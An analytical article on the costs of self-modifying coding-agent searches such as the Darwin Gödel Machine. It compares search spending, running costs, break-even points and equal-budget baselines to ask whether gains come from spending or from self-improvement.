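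The cost of testing a new record can also rise during a run. The DGM reserves its 200-task test for high scorers, so the first records on the way up from 20% cost $350 each to test. A late record could cost $1,167, more than three times as much, even if it took no more iterations to find.

The DGM's better agents also cost more to run, though Zhang and colleagues note that some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Running costs don't always rise during a run. SICA's average cost per problem fell from $1.98 over its first four agents to $1.79 over its last four, perhaps because its utility score is higher for cheaper agents. ELITE runs no tests during its search, so neither rising test costs nor longer tests can explain why its later points were so expensive.

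### How to detect a better modifier

Rising marginal cost is not evidence that self-modification has failed, because an improving modifier could still face harder problems, a ceiling and more expensive tests. A steady marginal cost does not show that self-modification works either, because a fixed modifier can produce one through inheritance alone. Telling an improving modifier from a fixed one requires looking at the children as a group instead of at the record holders.

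The simplest measurement is the average score of the children at each stage. It is less sensitive to luck than the best score, and the DGM and SICA already test the children. In SICA's run, the average rose from 18% to 45%. But the parents also improved, and even a fixed modifier produces better children from better parents.

Scoring the children in ELITE costs extra. Ren and colleagues sampled scores by running each of ten tasks on two different children and the merged agent in all seven generations that reached a merger, for a total of 210 task evaluations. At the DGM rerun's 5.6 cents per evaluation, these would cost about $12, more than the $8 search itself.

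If agents get better at editing scaffolds, the share of children that work should also rise during the run. Zhang and colleagues report 51.3% for the DGM's whole run, but comparing the first and last 20 iterations would be more informative. However, the share can rise just because later agents make smaller and safer changes.

The most direct measurement is the gain per child at a given parent score. In SICA's run, the first seven children scored on average 0.6 points above the best SWE-bench score so far, and the last eight scored 3.1 points below it. (The actual parents may have been different agents, because SICA chooses them by utility.) The later children had a much higher score to beat, and no early parent scored as high as the late ones, so we can't tell from this run whether the agents got worse at making improvements.

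In a single DGM run, the parent edits itself, so the quality of the modifier also can't be separated from the quality of the scaffold it starts with. An experiment could separate them by having the initial agent and a late agent each produce many children from the same scaffold, then comparing the children's average scores.

If the children's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% probability would take about 63 children from each modifier. Testing all 126 children on 60 tasks would cost about $44,000 at the original DGM's prices, twice the cost of the original run, or about $420 at the DeepSeek rerun's prices.

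## What the improved agent costs to use

The search is a one-off cost, but the agent it produces costs money every time someone uses it. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), a report on making scaffolds cheaper, combines the two costs for a scaffold that handles N tasks:

average cost per task = development cost / N + running cost per task

Using the agent on more tasks lowers the search cost per task but not the cost of running the agent on each one. *MESH-Harness* (2026) describes another search for better scaffolds, in which searching and testing on four sets of tasks cost $166.61 in total. Running the chosen scaffolds on the test tasks accounted for $1.98 of that.

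Zhang and colleagues don't report what each DGM agent costs to run, only that the better ones cost more than the initial one. The best SWE-bench agent's code explains part of the extra cost. At its default settings, the agent makes three full tries at every task, even if the first try passes all the tests the agent runs. It runs the project's existing tests on each usable edit and keeps the edit that does best, and a model breaks ties. The prompts for later tries also include the earlier edits and their test results, which adds input tokens.

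Other changes, such as viewing part of a file and replacing a single string, save tokens, so an attempt at a task could cost either more or less than three times as much as before.

### Cost per solved task

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of a correct answer as follows:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt succeeds

If attempts are independent, an agent with a 20% success rate needs five attempts on average to solve a task, and an agent with a 50% success rate needs two. The DGM's best agent is therefore cheaper per solved task as long as an attempt costs less than 2.5 times as much as the initial agent's. An attempt here means everything the agent does on a task, including all three tries. At $5.83 per attempt, the initial agent costs about $29 per solved task. (This and the other costs per solved task below are calculations.)

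Erol and colleagues define cost-of-pass for a single problem. The $29 is the average amount spent per task solved across a benchmark, so spending $29 on a particular task doesn't guarantee a solution. If the agent can never solve a task, its cost-of-pass for that task is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore include a human expert as an alternative, at the price of the expert's time.

Suppose that an engineer fixes whatever the agent fails to fix:

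expected cost per task = cost of an attempt + (1 − success rate) × engineer's cost per task

If the engineer costs $100 per task, the 30-point gain saves $30 per task on average. The improved agent would be worth using if an attempt cost up to $30 more than the initial agent's. The 2.5-times rule allows only $8.75 more because it leaves out the value of solving additional tasks. Both calculations assume that someone can recognise a failed attempt for free. Hidden tests do this on a benchmark, but a new bug report doesn't come with them.

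A better scaffold can also be cheaper to run. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, one agent from *SelfSearch* raised the score on 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 81.7% to 86.7%. The average cost per attempt fell from 2.14 to 1.69 cents, and the cost per solved task fell from 2.6 to 1.9 cents. The cost also fell by 36% on the 95 tasks that both agents solved, so the savings didn't come mainly from giving up early on hard tasks. In *HarnessFlow* (2026), scaffolds found by search cost an average of $0.232 per task, compared with $0.398 to $0.561 for hand-engineered scaffolds on the same model.

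### Giving the initial agent three tries

The reported 30-point gain is the difference in score between an agent that makes three attempts and one that makes a single attempt, so some of it may come from the extra attempts rather than from better tools. A fairer comparison would give the initial agent three attempts and the same method of choosing among them.

The initial agent could do surprisingly well with three tries at each task and a selector to choose among its edits. If it had a 20% chance on every task, its tries were independent, and the selector always picked a correct edit when there was one, it would solve 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the tasks, nearly as many as the DGM's best agent. If it always solved the same 20% of tasks and never the others, it would still solve only 20% with three tries. The true figure is somewhere in between, and probably well below 48.8%, because tasks differ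 in difficulty and a project's existing tests often don't show whether a new fix works.

Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison. They list six changes behind the best agent, and the fifth is the selection among three tries. The scores just before and after that change would give a first estimate of its effect, but the paper shows them only in a plot.

In a similar comparison of other agents, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) introduced three simple baseline agents that outperformed many complex ones on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, at much lower cost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing any elaborate agent against direct model calls and retries, and reporting accuracy and cost together, though it acknowledges that only one study supports this advice.

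*PACE* (2026) provides broader evidence from 474 comparisons between multi-agent systems and simple baselines. The multi-agent system was no more accurate than the baseline in 74% of them. Most comparisons had no cost data, so *PACE* could confirm in only 51 (11%) that the baseline was at least as accurate and cost no more.

In 105 comparisons with known costs, the baseline asked a model for five answers and took the most common one. It matched or beat the multi-agent system at no extra cost in 51 of them. The multi-agent system was more accurate in 26, and in seven of those it was also cheaper. These systems didn't come from archive searches, but the results show how often a more complex system fails to beat repeated sampling.

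Repeated sampling isn't always worth its price. Erol and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among three or four answers did not reduce the cost of a correct answer on any of six datasets. The DGM's agent may get more from its extra tries, since it runs tests on them instead of counting votes.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots accuracy against cost for nine benchmarks. On eight of them, a cheaper run was at least as accurate as the most expensive one. The choice of scaffold also greatly affected both accuracy and cost. Unlike SICA's, the DGM's rule for choosing parents ignores running cost, so its search does not favour the cheaper of two equally good agents.

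### Spreading the search cost over later tasks

The more tasks an improved agent handles, the less the search costs for each additional task it solves:

search cost per extra solved task = search cost / (number of tasks × gain in success rate)

The DGM's $22,000 search produced an agent that solved 30 more tasks per 100 than the initial agent. If the gain is the same on the user's own tasks, the search costs $73 per extra solved task over 1,000 tasks and $0.73 over 100,000. But if each attempt costs twice as much as the initial agent's, the additional $5.83 per attempt adds $19 per extra solved task, however many tasks there are. After about 3,800 tasks, this exceeds the search cost per extra solved task.

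*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) compares agents designed by a search like Meta Agent Search with the best agent from the initial library on cost per correct answer, including the cost of the search. In the best case, the designed agents broke even after about 15,000 questions on two datasets, one of reading comprehension and one of general knowledge. On mathematics and graduate-level science they never broke even, because their gains were too small to offset their higher running costs.

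The same method gives a break-even point for the DGM:

break-even number of tasks = search cost / (initial cost per attempt × ratio of success rates − new cost per attempt)

The improved agent's success rate is 2.5 times the initial agent's (50% versus 20%). The table uses an assumed cost for the initial agent of $5.83 per attempt, or $29.17 per solved task.

| Cost of an attempt, relative to initial agent | Cost per solved task, without search | Tasks needed to break even |
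|---|---|---|
| Same | $11.67 | 2,500 |
| 1.5 times | $17.50 | 3,800 |
| 2 times | $23.33 | 7,500 |
| 2.5 times | $29.17 | never |
| 3 times | $35.00 | never |

The result depends heavily on a running cost that nobody has published. If the three tries triple the cost of attempting a task, the search never recovers its cost on this measure, although a buyer who would otherwise pay an engineer $100 per task could still save money.

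Cheaper searches can break even sooner. The *SelfSearch* run with DeepSeek cost $4.03, and its agent saved 0.45 cents per SWE-bench task, so lower running costs alone would recover the cost of the search after about 900 tasks. Including the $6.80 spent testing the initial agent and both new agents on this benchmark raises the break-even point to about 2,400 tasks.

In *SkillMOO* (2026), optimising skills (written instructions for coding agents) cost $1.76 to $13.73 per task, and the savings covered this after 5 to 682 reuses, with a median of 45. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), generated skills cut one agent's running cost by 22%, but the saving shrank to under 3% once the $37.59 spent on writing them was spread over 300 tasks. Over 3,000 tasks, that $37.59 would equal less than 2% of the baseline cost.

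*Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) points out that a longer prompt costs more on every query, so with enough use the added cost can cancel out the money saved by using a cheap search to find the prompt.

### When the model changes

An improved scaffold has to stay useful long enough to recover its cost, and users often switch to newer models. Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents with models that had not attempted the benchmark tasks during the search:

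| Benchmark | Model | Initial agent | Best DGM agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

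The SWE-bench scaffold also helped other models. The gain was larger with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in the search. The initial agent scored no higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with its predecessor, so the agent's simple scaffold was probably limiting the newer model's score. Extra tries should also help any model whose results vary from one try to the next.

The Polyglot gains amount to about three tasks out of 225, which is within the noise, though Zhang and colleagues read them as evidence of transfer too. The initial agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored higher than the best DGM agent with o3-mini, so changing the model helped more than the whole search, though Claude costs more per token.

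Later scaffolds also carried over to other models. In *SelfSearch*, agents found with one company's models and run on the other company's model solved two to five more of 120 tasks than the initial agent. Without further search, the *MESH-Harness* scaffold scored 4.4 to 5.7 points higher than a rival search's scaffold on all four models tested.

However, newer models can make the improvement unnecessary. The initial agent in *SelfSearch* is adapted from the DGM's initial agent and has equally basic tools. Before any search, it solved 75.0% of the 120 tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, at about 1 cent per task, and 81.7% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, at about 2 cents per task. All 120 are among the 200 tasks on which the DGM's best agent scored 50.0%.

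*SelfSearch* appeared about 16 months after the DGM. A team with 1,000 tasks a month would have handled 16,000 in that time, and the DGM's search would have cost it $4.58 per extra task solved. This estimate favors the DGM, since other strong models came out in between.

Scaffolds still matter with strong models, but improving them gains less. The agents in *SelfSearch* rediscovered the DGM's string replacement and line-by-line viewing, yet improved by at most 5 points on SWE-bench Verified. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) tested an evolved scaffold with GPT-6-sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The evolved scaffold passed 291 of 356 trials, 3 percentage points more than the existing scaffold Terminus-2, which passed 280.

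*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) avoids the one-off cost by having the agent modify its scaffold while it works on each task. It solved 65.0% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with the 53.3% the DGM had solved in the comparison with HGM. But it started from mini-SWE-agent, a better scaffold than the DGM's initial one, so these results don't show which way of modifying agents works better. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 63.0% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks at 5 cents per attempted task, or about 8 cents per solved task.

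### The comparison with engineers' pay

Zhang and colleagues defend the DGM's cost by comparing it with human labour. They argue that many leading coding agents come from companies that employ full-time researchers and engineers, while the DGM reached a similar score without human intervention. They give no figures for wages or hours.

At an assumed $100 per hour, $22,000 pays for 220 hours of an engineer's time, or five and a half 40-hour weeks. One engineer could probably have matched the DGM's result in that time, given that Anthropic's simple scaffold reached about the same score. The $22,000 excludes pay for the researchers who designed the DGM and inspected its results. Companies' labour costs cover a whole product as well as a benchmark score.

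Someone who just needs a good agent can download OpenHands for free instead of spending $22,000 on a search. OpenHands is open source and had already matched the DGM's best agent.

The comparison is more favourable to the DGM on Polyglot. After a search that probably cost hundreds of dollars, the DGM's best agent far surpassed Aider, a coding agent that people had developed and tested against the benchmark for over a year. But Aider's developers were also building a tool for everyday programming.

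Cheaper models have since changed the comparison. The DGM rerun with DeepSeek cost $45, equal to 27 minutes of the same engineer's pay, although its agents didn't improve on held-out tasks. ELITE's search cost $8, less than five minutes' pay, and its agents gained 5 to 9 points on held-out tasks.

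## Whether spending or self-modification produces the gain

A run like the DGM's can raise its score in three ways. First, it makes many agents and keeps the best, so part of the gain comes from the number of attempts. Second, the run can spend more on promising parents from the archive, so that good changes build on one another. Third, the modifier may improve, so that later agents write better changes than the initial agent would have. Only the third way requires agents that edit themselves.

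The score rises during the run in all three cases, so a rising curve can't tell them apart. A comparison at equal spending could, because each explanation predicts something different when a run leaves one ingredient out:

| If the gain comes from | Same money, but the initial agent makes every modification | Same money, but every child is the initial agent's modification of itself | A late agent modifies the initial scaffold |
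|---|---|---|---|
| Trying many agents | Same score | Same score | Children no better than the initial agent's |
| The archive's choice of parents | Same score | Lower score | Children no better than the initial agent's |
| An improving modifier | Lower score, with a gap that widens as spending grows | Lower score | Better children |

A real run probably gains from all three, so what matters is the size of each share.

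### What the DGM's control runs compare

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three reduced versions. Two are the $10,000 control runs: the fixed-modifier baseline, where the initial agent makes every change, and the run without an archive. The third, a greedy version, lets agents edit themselves but always picks the best agent so far as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Cost on SWE-bench | Cost per SWE-bench point |
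|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | $22,000 | $733 |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported | – |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0% | 28.0% | $10,000 | $526 |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | $10,000 | $3,333 |

Every version had 80 iterations, so the comparison holds iterations equal and lets spending vary. The DGM has the highest score, but the fixed modifier has the lowest known cost per point. The DGM spent $12,000 more than the fixed modifier and scored 11 points higher, which is $1,091 for each extra point. (The costs per point are calculations.)

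Whether $1,091 was a good price depends on how much the fixed modifier would have gained from the same $12,000. At its average of $125 per iteration, the money would have paid for 96 more iterations, or 176 in total, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run the extra iterations.

The version without an archive also removes selection, because every working child replaces its parent even if it scores lower. Self-modification without selection raised the score by only 3 points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. This is strong evidence that keeping good agents matters, but it provides little evidence about whether an archive is the best way to keep them.

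The greedy version is a better test of the archive, because it keeps selection and self-modification and drops only the exploration of weaker agents. It finished about 10 points behind the DGM on SWE-bench, which is evidence for the archive's way of choosing parents. But this was a single run of unknown cost. Its score of 39.7% is not a whole number of tasks out of 200, so it probably comes from the shorter test, where the standard error is more than 6 points. ELITE, which keeps only one current agent, came within about one task of the DGM with DeepSeek.

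The 11-point gap between the DGM and the fixed modifier is also uncertain. If each final agent attempted 200 tasks and the results behave like independent random draws, the 95% range for the gap is about 1 to 21 points. That range excludes variation between whole runs, which could be larger.

### What another $12,000 might have bought

Zhang and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that a method that keeps improving is preferable, even if it costs more, to one that stagnates and may never match the DGM's performance. In their run with the fixed modifier, the agents improved early on and then levelled off.

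Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) argues in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that repeated revision brings smaller and smaller gains if the agent can only make the same kinds of changes, and that rewriting the scaffold might allow new kinds even though the model is frozen. The gain from extra rounds of revision on a public coding benchmark does shrink towards zero, but this could also be because the remaining tasks are fewer and harder. The paper proposes an experiment to test the idea but doesn't run it.

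A flat stretch at the end of one run is weak evidence of a ceiling. If the fixed modifier's 26 working agents were independent draws, with only luck determining which scored best, another 96 iterations would have produced about 31 more agents and a 54% chance (31/57) of a new record.

The new record would probably have been only slightly higher than the old one. The best-of-n formula gives an expected best score 1.98 standard deviations above the average with 26 draws and 2.30 with 57. If the agents' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the additional draws add about 3 points, for a final score of about 42%. Independent draws could close the whole gap only if the standard deviation were about 34 points, which is implausible.

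The estimate from independent draws ignores inheritance, however. If the fixed modifier had kept up its average pace of 19 points per 80 iterations, it would have reached 62%. The DGM's 50.0% lies between these two estimates, and the fixed modifier would have matched it by continuing at just under half its earlier pace. The reported levelling-off suggests a result near the lower end of that range, but nobody knows where a longer run would have finished.

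The public logs allow an equal-spend comparison at $10,000. At an average of $275 per iteration, the DGM had spent that much after about 36 iterations. If its best agent scored below the fixed modifier's 39.0% at that point, the fixed modifier was the better use of $10,000, regardless of the DGM's later results. Zhang and colleagues plot the DGM's score at that point but don't give the number. The logs would also show whether spending was even across iterations, as this estimate assumes.

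### Better changes or more working agents

Of the DGM's children, 51.3% worked, compared with 32.5% of the fixed modifier's. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that self-improvement makes agents better at generating new agents. But every working child gets a longer test, so the higher rate also helps explain why the DGM cost more.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used the public logs to compare each child with its parent on the tasks both had attempted, to find out whether the changes themselves got better. A typical modification in the DGM's SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

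The analysis then simulated each run with modifications whose gains and losses in score average out to zero. It kept the DGM's usual rules for choosing parents and admitting children, and used the actual run's share of working children, spread of score changes and test noise.

| SWE-bench run | Average change from parent to child | Standard deviation | Best score in simulations: median (5–95% range) | Best score in the run |
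|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | +1.1 points | 7.2 | 51% (37–65%) | 50% |
| Fixed modifier | −0.7 points | 6.9 | 44% (31–59%) | 39% |
| No archive | +0.1 points | 3.3 | 24% (23–27%) | 23% |

Keeping the best of many neutral changes is therefore enough to produce all three results. It also produces 7 points of the 11-point gap observed between the DGM and the fixed modifier, even when their changes have the same average quality. Most of the simulated gap probably comes from the difference in the share of working children, since the two runs had similar spreads.

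The ranges also imply a standard deviation of about 8.5 points between repeated runs, so comparing one run of each version can prove little. If the results follow a normal distribution, a fixed-modifier run would beat a DGM run more than a quarter of the time, even though the DGM's median is 7 points higher.

He presents the simulations as a check that selection is sufficient to explain the gap, not as proof that nothing else contributed. Their settings come from the same runs they reproduce. The logs can't rule out that self-editing agents write somewhat better changes. The average change was 1.8 points better in the DGM run, with a 95% range of about −1.8 to +5.4 points if the changes are treated as independent. Over six generations, that advantage would add up to about 11 points, enough to explain the whole gap.

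Two other findings are evidence against the modifier having improved. In the DGM run, better parents did not make better changes; the estimated effect of parent quality was slightly negative, though compatible with zero. The average change in score also fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. However, later agents have fewer obvious flaws to fix, so a modifier could improve and still produce smaller gains.

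The diagnoses don't seem to have helped target the changes either. Of 145 modifications across the DGM's runs and controls, 12 produced a child that solved the failed task that had prompted the change. The expected number was 16.4 if the choice of task made no difference. In some SWE-bench iterations, the program skips the diagnosis and assigns a goal written by its designers, such as avoiding empty edits. Those changes raised the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for changes based on a diagnosis.

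The diagnoses may still have been useful, because the prompt is for general improvements, and a change that helps every task equally won't favour the task that prompted it. But the result is consistent with the search gaining more from choosing among changes than from knowing in advance which change to make.

The modifier did become more reliable. The share of attempts that produced a working child rose from 43% in the first half of the DGM's SWE-bench run to 55% in the second half. With the fixed modifier, it fell from 42% to 23%. In the data from both benchmarks, the fixed modifier's odds of producing a working child fell by about 60% with each 10-point rise in the parent's score, while the odds for self-editing agents rose by about 30%.

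One possible reason is that the initial agent's edit tool can only overwrite whole files, which becomes riskier as the scaffold grows, while later agents had tools for smaller edits. If so, self-modification mattered mainly because it let the agents keep editing their own code safely as it grew.

The value of this reliability depends on how much a failure costs. On SWE-bench, failed children are cheap to test, and the DGM produced more working agents than the fixed modifier over the same number of iterations but fewer per dollar. The total cost per working agent was $537 with the DGM and $385 with the fixed modifier. For $22,000, the DGM produced 41 working agents, while the fixed modifier would have produced about 57 at its average rate. Even if only 23% of the fixed modifier's additional children had worked, it would have produced about 53, because a higher failure rate would have lowered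 the average cost of an iteration.

The result is different on Polyglot, because testing is cheap and a failed modification wastes a larger share of the money. Self-editing produced a working agent in 75% of attempts, compared with 23% for the fixed modifier. If writing a modification costs $3, which is within the range estimated earlier, and most children stop after ten tasks, a working agent costs about $5 with self-editing and $17 with the fixed modifier. Reliable self-modification would therefore save money on Polyglot even if the changes themselves were no better.

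### Simple sampling with the same budget

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether elaborate searches do better than repeated sampling on the same budget. It uses two baselines. In independent sampling, a model writes many programs from the same prompt and the best one is selected. In sequential sampling, the model also sees a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs until the final selection.

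The comparison covered four kinds of problem:

| Problem | Budget for each method | Elaborate method | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | matched or beat it on 4 | matched or beat it on 6 |
| Ten machine learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | matched or beat it on 2 | matched or beat it on 6 |
| Ten optimisation problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | beat it on 8 | beat it on 8 |
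| Scaffolds for AIME questions | about 50 to 90 tests | ShinkaEvolve, Meta Agent Search | no clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | not tested |

ShinkaEvolve is an open-source program-evolution system, and AIDE searches for solutions to machine learning tasks. Their rules for choosing and combining programs gave them no consistent advantage over simple sampling, which suggests that most of the gain comes from trying many candidates.

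The scaffold experiment most closely resembles the DGM. Each method designed a series of calls to the small model GPT-4.1 nano to answer questions from the AIME mathematics competition. The best scaffold from every search lost more than 10% in accuracy between the 2024 questions used to choose it and the 2025 questions used to test it. A hand-written scaffold that took a majority vote lost about 5%, and on the test questions it beat all the scaffolds from the original searches.

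The searches had selected scaffolds that had scored well by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the winners ten times instead of three, accuracy on the 2024 questions fell as well, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. Retesting the most promising candidates before the final choice led independent sampling to a better scaffold, about as good as a majority vote among ten answers. Retesting spends money on measurement instead of on more candidates or a better modifier.

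Factors outside the search often mattered more than the search. ShinkaEvolve found the best known result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, and in one of three runs without them. On another problem, a better mathematical formulation improved every method's result by more than any search had achieved with the old formulation.

These results apply only partly to the DGM. Every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested keeps the procedure that writes new programs fixed, so the experiments can't measure the gain from improving that procedure. They do show that an archive and careful choice of parents can add little when a model can write a good program from scratch. An agent's scaffold may be different, because useful tools and procedures can accumulate over many edits.

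For the DGM, independent sampling would mean making every child by modifying the initial agent. The changes He measured allow a rough estimate of the result. If 41 working children averaged 21.1% with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, the best would score about 37%. That is well below the DGM's 50.0%, which suggests that building on earlier agents helped. The estimate could be too low, since the first changes to a crude scaffold may vary more than later ones.

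The choice of procedure can matter as little when agents revise their own instructions as it did for simple sampling. In a separate experiment by He, a small model revised its instructions in eight steps, either rewriting them in full or editing one part at a time. The experiment compared both methods with GEPA, an established prompt optimiser, on a budget matched to the full rewrites. All three methods gained 13 to 15 points on held-out questions by removing an error planted in the instructions, but none gained measurably when there was no planted error.

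### A deep search and a shallow one

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, gave several scaffold searches the same number of task evaluations, counting preparatory ones. They ran each search twelve times with each of two models on each of two benchmarks. Every run used 9,280 evaluations on Polyglot or 8,496 on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems.

Their method predicts how good a change will be before testing it. It starts by making 96 changes, 48 to the initial scaffold and 48 to its children, and running each changed scaffold four times on 16 tasks. It then converts the text of each change into eight numbers and fits a linear formula:

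predicted score = a × parent's score + b₁x₁ + … + b₈x₈ + c

The x values describe the change, and the run fits the coefficients to the 96 results. In each of 24 further steps, the model writes eight changes, and the search tests only the one with the highest predicted score. The archive keeps the four best agents.

Taking the best of the 96 preparatory changes is also a search. The table compares this method with HGM, which spent the entire budget building and testing a family tree of agents. All scores are averages on held-out tasks.

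| Model and benchmark | Initial agent | Best of the 96 changes | HGM | Predicting before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

The best of the 96 changes is at most two modifications away from the initial scaffold, yet it achieved 41% to 67% of HGM's gain, so much of the improvement does not require a long chain of self-modifications. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shallow search trailed HGM by 1.4 points on HumanEval+ (within the noise) and by 3.4 points on Polyglot (at the edge of the noise).

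The shallow search used 6,144 evaluations to test its 96 changes, which was only 72% of the full budget on HumanEval+ and 66% on Polyglot. If early evaluations produce more gain than later ones, two-thirds of the budget should produce more than two-thirds of the gain. In all four settings, the shallow search's share of the gain was smaller than its share of the budget, which favours the deeper search. Part of the shortfall may come from how the winners were selected, since the shallow search's winner was chosen on only 16 tasks and HGM's on 48 or 64.

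Predicting before testing had the highest average in every setting, but its lead over HGM was small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the lead was 1.9 points, with a 95% range of −0.9 to 4.7. A version that predicted from the parent's score alone did 2.8 points worse than the full method in the same setting, with a range of 0.7 to 5.0. So, at least in that setting, information about the change itself helped direct the search.

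The experiment by Darzi and colleagues is the best of these comparisons on repetition and spending. It suggests that many tries and good direction both contribute to the gain. But it has no fixed-modifier baseline, so it can't measure the effect of an improving modifier.

### Experiments that change the modifier

*Hyperagents* provides the strongest evidence that the modifier, the part of an agent that modifies agents, can itself improve. Its agents can rewrite both the modifier and the part that solves tasks. In five runs of 100 iterations, the median score on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper was 0.710 with an improving modifier and 0.0 with a fixed one. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, the median scores were 0.372 and 0.213, respectively.

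The initial agent's score of 0.0 on the paper task exaggerates the difference. It scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a modifier could gain a great deal just by fixing the format. The runs also had the same number of iterations but didn't spend the same amount. Agents that fail a short first test skip the longer one, so runs with many failures presumably cost less.

A second experiment separates the modifier from the agent it works on. It took modifiers from the completed runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each modifier stayed fixed for 50 iterations, and the measure was the gain of the best agent it produced:

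| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Only the agent that solves tasks | 0.100 |
| Only the modifier | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The improved modifier achieved nearly the whole gain when it started from the same agent that the initial modifier had failed to improve. Neither more iterations nor a better starting scaffold can explain this. The improved modifiers had acquired useful procedures, such as recording which changes worked and keeping notes for later iterations.

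This comparison leaves out what the improved modifier cost. By the token estimates in *Hyperagents*, an earlier run used about 84 million tokens. That would pay for about 150 more iterations on the grading task, if each child graded 200 solutions. A run that started from scratch and also improved its modifier reached 0.610 after 200 iterations. At roughly equal total spending, then, the transferred modifier and the fresh start arrived at about the same score. The transferred modifier was a head start, which saves money only if someone reuses it. (The token comparison is a calculation.)

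The original DGM's modifiers had a median gain of 0.0 on the same test. *Hyperagents* had adapted the DGM by hand to the paper and robot tasks before moving its modifiers to mathematics grading. They may still have become better at modifying coding agents, since none of these tasks involved writing software. But on Polyglot, where the original DGM works as designed, the fully rewritable version did no better. Its median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 iterations, compared with 14.2% to 30.7% for the DGM.

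*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in agents that play text-based games. On new instances of a combat game, the initial scaffold scored 0.751. This rose to 1.207 with a fixed modifier and 1.326 with one that could rewrite itself, so the fixed modifier achieved 79% of the gain. The comparison covers one game and doesn't equalise spending. Changing the language model made a larger difference, with self-rewriting versions scoring from 0.941 to 1.326.

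A self-modifying system can also improve without rewriting its modifier, even when it is allowed to. In the main experiment by Xu and colleagues, the system from *Hyperagents* could change its entire code, but none of the 345 changes that survived in its final agents altered the modifier. The system still improved on new instances of five of the six games, and it scored 1.433 on the combat game, higher than any version that did rewrite its modifier.

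*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to controlling for money. Its system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does machine learning research. Each version of the agent gets a fixed dollar budget per task for model calls and running its code, so it can't raise its score by spending more on each task, whereas a DGM agent can do so by adding attempts.

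One run produced 99 new versions over eight days. Seven set a new record, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers had developed over two years. The gain also appeared on four held-out benchmarks. But that human-engineered agent wrote every modification, so the sustained improvement came from a fixed modifier.

The number of record scores doesn't add much to this evidence, because chance alone would produce about as many. If 100 scores are independent draws from one distribution, they will set 4.2 new records on average after the first score. The main run had seven, and two repeats had two and four, an average of 4.3. This comparison assumes that the repeats were as long as the main run and ignores versions that crashed. The held-out results are better evidence that the agents really improved.

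Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the discovered agents as the modifier. It kept producing improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it was better than the human-engineered modifier, because the results were noisy and more runs were too expensive. So the one experiment here that both capped the agents' spending and changed the modifier was inconclusive.

### Designing an equal-spend test

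Self-modification is one way of spending compute, so the two are not always alternative explanations for a gain. A more reliable modifier makes a run use more compute, and a better modifier may need a large budget before its advantage appears.

Suppose a fixed modifier gains 10 points from the first $10,000 and 5 from the second, while an improving modifier gains 10 and then 15. The two are equal at $10,000, but the improving modifier is 10 points ahead at $20,000. That lead depends on both the better modifier and the additional money, so it makes no sense to divide it into a share for compute and a share for self-improvement. A test can instead measure how much each method gains at each budget.

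A test of whether spending or self-modification produces the gain would stop every run at the same total cost, calculated from one price list and including diagnoses, modifications, failed children and task evaluations. It would record the best agent at several budgets. A cap on the cost of each task attempt, as in AIDE², would prevent an agent from gaining just by trying each task more often. All versions would also need the same models, tasks, initial agent and prompts.

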